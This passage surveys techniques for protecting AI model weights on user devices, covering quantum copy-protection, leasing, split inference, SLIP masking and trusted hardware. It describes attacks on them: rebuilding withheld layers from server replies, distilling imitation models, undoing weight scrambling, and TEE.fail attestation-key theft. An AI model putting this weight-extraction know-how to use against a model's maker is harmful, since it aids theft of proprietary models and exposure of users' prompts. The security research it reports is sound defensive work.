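For programs that can't be learned this way, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. According to *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023), Aaronson showed how to protect any such program that gives yes-or-no answers, but only with a quantum oracle, an imaginary sealed box that everyone can use and nobody can open. Later researchers replaced this with an oracle that performs ordinary calculations. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) shows how to protect programs that compute a value and compare it with a secret one, as a password check does, but it also relies on an idealised assumption.

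In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2020) proved that no method can protect every unlearnable program. They constructed programs that nobody can work out from their answers alone, but that anyone can convert back into ordinary code from any efficient quantum version. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a standard mathematical problem, is hard for quantum computers, and that people can compute on encrypted quantum data. The proof doesn't establish whether a language model is one of these programs.

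### Returning and deleting software

Ananth and La Placa also proposed secure software leasing, which is less ambitious than copy-protection and closer to an expiry date. The owner keeps a secret key and sends the customer a quantum state that runs the program. When the lease ends, the customer returns the state and the owner checks it with the key. If it passes, the customer should have nothing left that runs the program. An ordinary file can't give this assurance because, as *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) notes, nobody can stop a user from keeping a copy.

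The guarantee covers only copies that work with the owner's official software. Ananth and La Placa compare this to protecting Microsoft Office, supposing that a pirated copy matters only if it runs on Windows. The comparison suits a product that people buy for its compatibility, but not stolen model weights, which a thief can run with free software.

Their scheme handles a subset of the programs that compare a result with a secret value, and the impossibility proof also applies to leasing. Later work has mostly reduced the assumptions needed for simple programs. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (2020) describes time-limited software and the recall of faulty software as possible uses. The 2021 paper protects point functions, which give a "yes" for a single secret input, without unproven assumptions if one of the two people running the program is honest.

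In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described certified deletion, a scheme that lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove they have deleted it. The sender writes random bits onto quantum particles in two incompatible ways, so that reading a particle in one way destroys anything written in the other. Bits written the first way hide the message, and bits written the second way serve as a check. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle the second way and sends back the results. If the check bits are correct, the sender can be confident that the hidden message is gone, even if the recipient later obtains the key. This holds however powerful the recipient's computer is.

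However, the recipient has to delete the message before receiving the key. A customer with a leased model needs the key from the first day, and once the phone has decrypted the weights, they are ordinary data. Leasing decryption keys, the subject of the 2023 paper, has the same problem. Customers who could not copy the quantum key and returned it on time could still keep everything they had decrypted with it.

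### One-time tokens for AI models

Quantum states can't turn every program into a one-time program either. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012), by Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, proved this for all but trivial cases. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, reading the output doesn't disturb the quantum state. The user can write the output down, run the calculation backwards to restore the state, and run the program on another input.

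Programs that choose their answers partly at random are more promising, because reading a random answer can change the state permanently. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a weaker definition of one-time security. Any such program can meet this definition if its answers are random enough and the protected version contains an ordinary sealed oracle. Without the oracle, the paper shows how to protect certain cryptographic functions and proves that some random programs can't be protected at all.

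Language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024), by Gunn and Movassagh of Google, describes a quantum token that allows one run of a randomized program, and it explicitly includes generative AI. The token's size doesn't depend on the size of the program. A model's maker could in principle send a customer a thousand tokens for a thousand answers.

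The proof requires the program's answers to have high min-entropy, meaning that even the most likely answer must be improbable. A long story easily meets this condition, but if a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 99% of the time, the min-entropy is only about 0.01 bits, and a user could probably reuse the token. The proof also treats the program as a black box that the user can't look inside.

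On a phone, the weights are ordinary numbers in memory, so a quantum token would be another check that a thief could leave out. To prevent this, the maker would have to disguise the whole model so that its owner could run it but not separate the weights from the check. Indistinguishability obfuscation could do this in theory, but nobody can apply it to a program with billions of parameters. Phones also have no quantum memory to store a token until the customer needs it. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) aims to remove the need for this storage in both one-time programs and copy-protection.

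## Keeping part of the model on a server

Leasing a model doesn't stop a thief, because the phone must at some point hold all the decrypted weights. The maker can avoid this by putting most of the model on the phone and keeping the rest on a server, which the phone must contact for every answer. A copy of the phone's files is then incomplete, and the maker can have the server refuse one account without affecting the others. A refused phone can't get any new answers, whereas a revoked disc player can still open old discs.

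Keeping part of a model on a server protects it only if the rest cannot work properly without that part. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a 2026 blog post, describes how Microsoft Paint generates images on the computer's own chip but first sends the user's prompt to Microsoft for approval. Microsoft can therefore refuse anyone who uses Paint, but someone who extracted the weights could run them without the approval, just as they could run them without a date check.

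The missing part also has to stay on the server. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (Verma, 2021) describes a method in which an Android app leaves out the model's last layer and can fetch it when needed. Once the phone has attached that layer, it holds the whole model, and an owner with full control of the phone can copy it.

### What the server keeps

A maker can divide the work in several ways, which differ mainly in what a refused phone can still do.

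| Arrangement | What the phone sends | What the server withholds | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some layers on the server | Intermediate results for every token | The missing layers | The phone can't produce sensible answers |
| An adapter on the server | Intermediate results | The weights for a special skill | The general model still works |
| A retrieval source on the server | A search query | A collection of documents | The model still works, without new facts |
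| A larger model on the server | The whole request | The larger model | The phone's smaller model still works |

Keeping layers on the server leaves a thief with the least of the model. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system in which the user's computer holds the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, and a rented server holds the 28 in between. Cunningham wanted to keep the user's text from the server, but this layout would also keep most of the weights from the user.

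A retrieval source is a collection of documents that the model searches before it answers. If the documents change daily, as prices and court rulings do, a customer needs the new ones as well as the old, so they are more like new films than new versions of a model. A thief who is shut out misses the new documents each day.

Apple sends its most demanding requests to the larger models on its Private Cloud Compute servers. The most capable of them, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software. If Apple refused requests from a phone, its owner would lose those abilities but keep the on-device model, which someone could still copy. That copy may fall behind quickly. Apple reports that its graders preferred this year's standard server model on 64.7% of prompts and last year's on 8.7%. For the smaller on-device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%.

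### Rebuilding a missing layer

The phone's owner may be able to work out the missing part from the server's replies. Suppose the server withholds a single linear layer, which only multiplies its input by a grid of weights *W*. The phone sends a list of *d* numbers, *x*, and gets back *y* = *Wx*. The owner can make the phone send any list. A list with a 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else returns the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 along returns the other columns, so *d* requests reveal the whole layer. Mistral 7B passes lists of 4,096 numbers between its layers, so 4,096 requests would be enough.

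A server could easily notice such odd requests, but ordinary ones work too. The owner needs *d* inputs that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With the inputs as the columns of a grid *X* and the replies as the columns of *Y*,

*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*<sup>−1</sup>

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) describe this attack on an unprotected version of their own system. The attack takes very little effort because each token in a prompt gives the layer a separate input. A single text of about 3,000 words could supply all 4,096 inputs, though rounding in the replies would require some extra queries.

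A withheld LoRA adapter is no safer than a withheld linear layer if the server returns its raw output, because the adapter is also linear. Replacing the layer after someone has copied it doesn't help either, since they still have the complete old version.

The missing part is much harder to learn if the maker withholds several consecutive layers, along with the nonlinear functions between them. One such function replaces negative numbers with zero, which discards information, and after a few of these steps the owner no longer has a simple set of equations to solve. The server can also return less information by keeping the final layers and sending back only the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each reply then carries at most 15 bits, compared with about 65,000 bits for a list of 4,096 numbers.

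### Masking what the phone sees

Microsoft researchers designed SLIP (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) to split individual layers between a phone and a server without exposing the server's part. The phone does most of the arithmetic, and the server keeps the most valuable weights. Jain and colleagues later published a fuller security proof.

SLIP uses singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of weights as a sum of simple components ranked by how strongly they affect the output. The server keeps the top few, *W*<sup>C</sup>, and the phone gets the rest, *W*<sup>D</sup>. The server must keep more than one because the components are all at right angles to each other, so an attacker could work out the direction of a single missing one from those on the phone. Refael and colleagues showed that the attacker could then recover it with a few queries. By the same reasoning, if the server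 returned raw results for a square layer, an attacker could recover *k* missing components with about *k* queries, far fewer than 4,096.

SLIP therefore hides the intermediate results from the phone. All calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number, and each layer takes four steps:

1. Before the conversation, the server picks a random mask *r* and calculates *W*<sup>D</sup>*r*.
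2. It adds the mask to the layer's input, *a*, and sends *a* + *r* to the phone.
3. The phone multiplies this by *W*<sup>D</sup> and returns the result.
4. The server subtracts *W*<sup>D</sup>*r*, adds its own part, *W*<sup>C</sup>*a*, and applies the nonlinear function.

For example, if the prime is 101, the input is 7, the mask is 58 and the phone's weight is 3, the server sends 7 + 58 = 65. The phone computes 3 × 65 = 195, divides by 101 and returns the remainder, 94. The server has already computed 3 × 58 = 174, which leaves a remainder of 73. It subtracts 73 from 94 to get 21, which is the weight times the input, 3 × 7. The phone receives only 65, which it could have received for any input, because every mask is equally likely.

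Jain and colleagues proved that this exchange reveals nothing to the phone beyond the model's inputs, its final outputs and the weights the phone already has. They also added a check that is nearly certain to catch a phone returning false results. The masks cancel exactly, so the model loses no accuracy.

However, the proof assumes that the weights on the phone don't help the owner rebuild the rest, and the evidence for that is experimental. In three language models, removing fewer than ten components from certain layers ruined the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from around 10 to thousands. The researchers then tried to repair Microsoft's Phi-2 by retraining the remaining parts on a public set of instructions, but failed when the phone held between 92% and 97.5% of the model. They made only ten passes through one modest dataset, though, and a thief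 with a bigger budget might do better.

The masks also require a lot of computation. Calculating *W*<sup>D</sup>*r* takes the server as many multiplications as the phone does in step 3, and each mask can be used safely only once. Refael and colleagues estimate that SLIP leaves the cloud 1.5% of a model's operations when a third of its layers are split. That figure can't include the masks, which would add about a third of the model's arithmetic. The server can do this work at quiet times, though that doesn't reduce the amount.

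### Copying the answers

Even with perfect masking, the customer sees the model's answers and can train another model on them. The new model may have very different weights and even a different design, but it learns to respond in the same way to the kinds of questions the customer asked. Refael and colleagues say that nobody has a rigorous defence against this, only improvised ones such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the replies. Cheng and colleagues proved that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries.

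Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, give a rough idea of how well an attacker can imitate a protected model with very little data. They retrained public models on 1% of the data for a task, which they assume the attacker collects by querying the protected model. Starting instead from the protected model's real weights gave accuracy 1.46 times as high on average, so the imitations were about two thirds as accurate. Some of the imitations' accuracy is due to chance, because one task was to label film reviews positive or negative, and guessing gets half of those right. The tests are also narrow, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker could copy a general assistant.

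If the maker notices someone collecting answers, it can close the account, but it can't withdraw the answers already collected or the student model trained on them.

### A trusted processor instead of a server

A phone could run the withheld part offline if it kept that part in a trusted execution environment. The maker could then no longer refuse individual requests, but could still decline to renew a lease. The main obstacle is the model's size. *Amulet* (2025) explains that these environments often have too little memory for a large model, so most designs split it. Some leave the layers outside the environment unprotected. Others scramble those layers' weights, do the heavy multiplication on the graphics processor, and unscramble the results inside the environment.

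The scrambling has to take little computation to undo, which has repeatedly made it weak. Zhou and colleagues found that many published designs combine the same four tricks: shuffling the columns of a grid of weights, rescaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a simple pattern to the whole grid. None of these fully hides the direction of each column. If the maker started from a public model, as the researchers assume, the protected columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones, so an attacker can match each protected column to its public counterpart.

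Key changes also help their attack. The trusted part periodically scrambles the same weights again with new keys, so that attackers can't study one scrambled copy for too long. Each change gives the owner another view of those weights. The attack needs four views to remove the added pattern, then finishes with the same 1% of task data. The resulting copies were 1.45 times as accurate as the imitations, close to the 1.46 achieved with the real weights.

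One of the defeated designs, ArrowCloak, was presented at a leading security conference only in 2025, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another way to break it. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scramble that mixes rows and columns. It reduced their attack to the level of imitation on average, but they tested only the existing attack and did not adapt it to the new defence.

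SLIP's fresh masks would avoid these weaknesses, but a phone's trusted environment is too slow to prepare a new mask for every calculation. Some designs therefore store a small set of masks and combine them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this is unsafe even if the trusted hardware is perfect. With ten stored masks, for example, every combined mask is a mixture of the same ten, and someone who watches enough calculations can separate that mixture from the data. The paper's attack on one such design, TransLinkGuard, recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. SLIP would be at risk only if its operator also combined stored masks instead of generating fresh ones.

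*TZ-LLM* (2025) avoids scrambling by bringing the phone's AI accelerator under the control of TrustZone, a trusted environment built into Arm processors. TrustZone does not require memory to be encrypted, so the paper leaves protection against physical attacks on memory to future hardware. This is a serious gap when the attacker owns the phone.

### When a processor's keys leak

A model's maker that sends weights to trusted hardware has to know that the hardware is genuine. Many such processors therefore hold a secret attestation key and use it to sign a statement of what software they are running. The maker's server checks the signature before it sends anything.

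In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail on the trusted environments in Intel and AMD servers. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). They could then bypass Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run AI programs with no trusted environment. Someone with a stolen key can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, and a maker that trusted the signature would send that person its weights.

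Intel responded much as AACS LA did in 2007. It updated its revocation lists so that servers would reject statements made with the key that the researchers had used in a public demonstration. It told operators to refresh their lists after 9 November 2025, because a server with an older list would still accept the key. If a thief had used that key to receive a model on 8 November, the new list would have stopped the thief from using it to get the next version, but the thief would still have had the first model.

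New keys may not stay secret for long either. Intel can update the software that protects a processor, and its *Platform Security Guidance* explains that other companies can then check for the update through attestation. But an update can't redesign the memory encryption in a chip. When two other teams published physical attacks earlier in 2025, Intel said that its memory encryption was not meant to prevent them, and that it did not plan to list them in the public register of security flaws.

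Phones may be worse off. *SGX.fail* describes Intel's SGX as the only trusted environment designed to recover from a compromise, unlike TrustZone and AMD's equivalent. But Intel has dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, so a maker can't count on it in a new home computer.

### What customers and makers pay

A split model needs a connection for every answer, and the connection limits its speed. In Cunningham's system, the user's computer and the server exchange data at least once per step, and each exchange took about 80 milliseconds. Mistral 7B produced 8.7 to 9.3 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read, and a 12-billion-parameter model produced 7.8 to 8.7. These speeds include a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in a single exchange. It gained only 0.2 to 0.3 tokens per step on average, and the text was identical to what the undivided model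 would have written. When another hosting company routed the traffic through a distant relay, the speed fell to 1.2 tokens a second.

SLIP needs more exchanges, one for each split layer. Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified Llama 2 and estimated 150 milliseconds of work on the device, 71 milliseconds of data transfer and less than one millisecond of work on the server. Over a connection like Cunningham's, a 32-layer model with a third of its layers split would spend nearly a second per token waiting. Sending a hard request to a larger model avoids this because the whole answer needs only one exchange.

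Splitting does not keep the user's words private, even if only intermediate results leave the phone. Cunningham trained an attack that recovered about 59% of the tokens when the user's computer ran two layers before sending anything, and about 35% when it ran eight. Those figures assume that the server's operator doesn't know the weights on the user's computer, but a maker that splits its own model knows all of them. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested this case with ten models of up to 30 billion parameters. They started from random inputs and adjusted them until the phone's layers would have produced the numbers that the server received. Between 96% and 100% of the tokens they recovered were correct, including in conversations between patients and doctors. They also designed a way to make the text harder to recover by adding noise, which slightly reduces the quality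 of the answers.

*SpliTEE* (2026) notes that hosting a model remotely already hides its weights, and uses trusted hardware on the server to hide the user's prompts from the company running the server. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. It has now extended the system to Nvidia processors in Google's data centres and promises the same guarantees there. In general, though, a server's operator has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires, so attestation may not protect users from the operator.

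The maker pays for the computing for as long as customers use the model. In Cunningham's layout, the server runs 28 of 32 layers and stores working data for each conversation, so the maker saves little by using the customer's hardware. Apple's approach is cheaper to run because the phone can answer easy requests without the server.

A model that keeps some of its layers on a server stops working on every phone when the maker stops paying for the server or goes bankrupt. The fault that kept apps from opening their encrypted models in July 2025 cleared after about a day, but a company that closes a service has no reason to bring it back.

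### The case for keeping control

Some people object to this dependence even when the server works. Cheng and colleagues want makers to be paid and to enforce rules of use, but they also list what customers lose when a company keeps its model behind a server. The company can filter what customers write, alter the answers or replace the model without their consent. Customers can't check how the model behaves or be sure that their data stays private. With the weights on their own machines, they can choose a version, keep it and adapt it to their work.

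Saini and colleagues give practical reasons why some customers need the complete model nearby. Legal or competitive concerns may prevent businesses from sharing confidential data with an outside company. A robot or a self-driving car must keep working when it loses its connection. A split model would exclude these customers, however well it protected the maker.

Paint shows how much control a company can keep over a program that runs locally. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* reports that Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account and an internet connection, and that the server may return a modified prompt. Paint also embeds a hidden identifier, supplied by Microsoft, in each picture, and users can't turn this off. Microsoft hasn't said how long it keeps the records. According to the post, the evidence doesn't support press reports that the identifiers reveal who made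 a picture. One reason it gives for keeping such controls on a server is that a company can respond to new forms of abuse within hours, without waiting for customers to update their software.

That is a good reason to check requests to a model that could do serious harm, but a weaker reason to put a server between people and a tool that summarises their messages, especially when free models can do the same job offline. A maker could meet part of the objection by promising to publish the missing layers if it ever closes the service. It would lose little by doing this for a commercial product, since the model would be old by then, but publishing the missing layers of a dangerous model would remove the protection the server provided.
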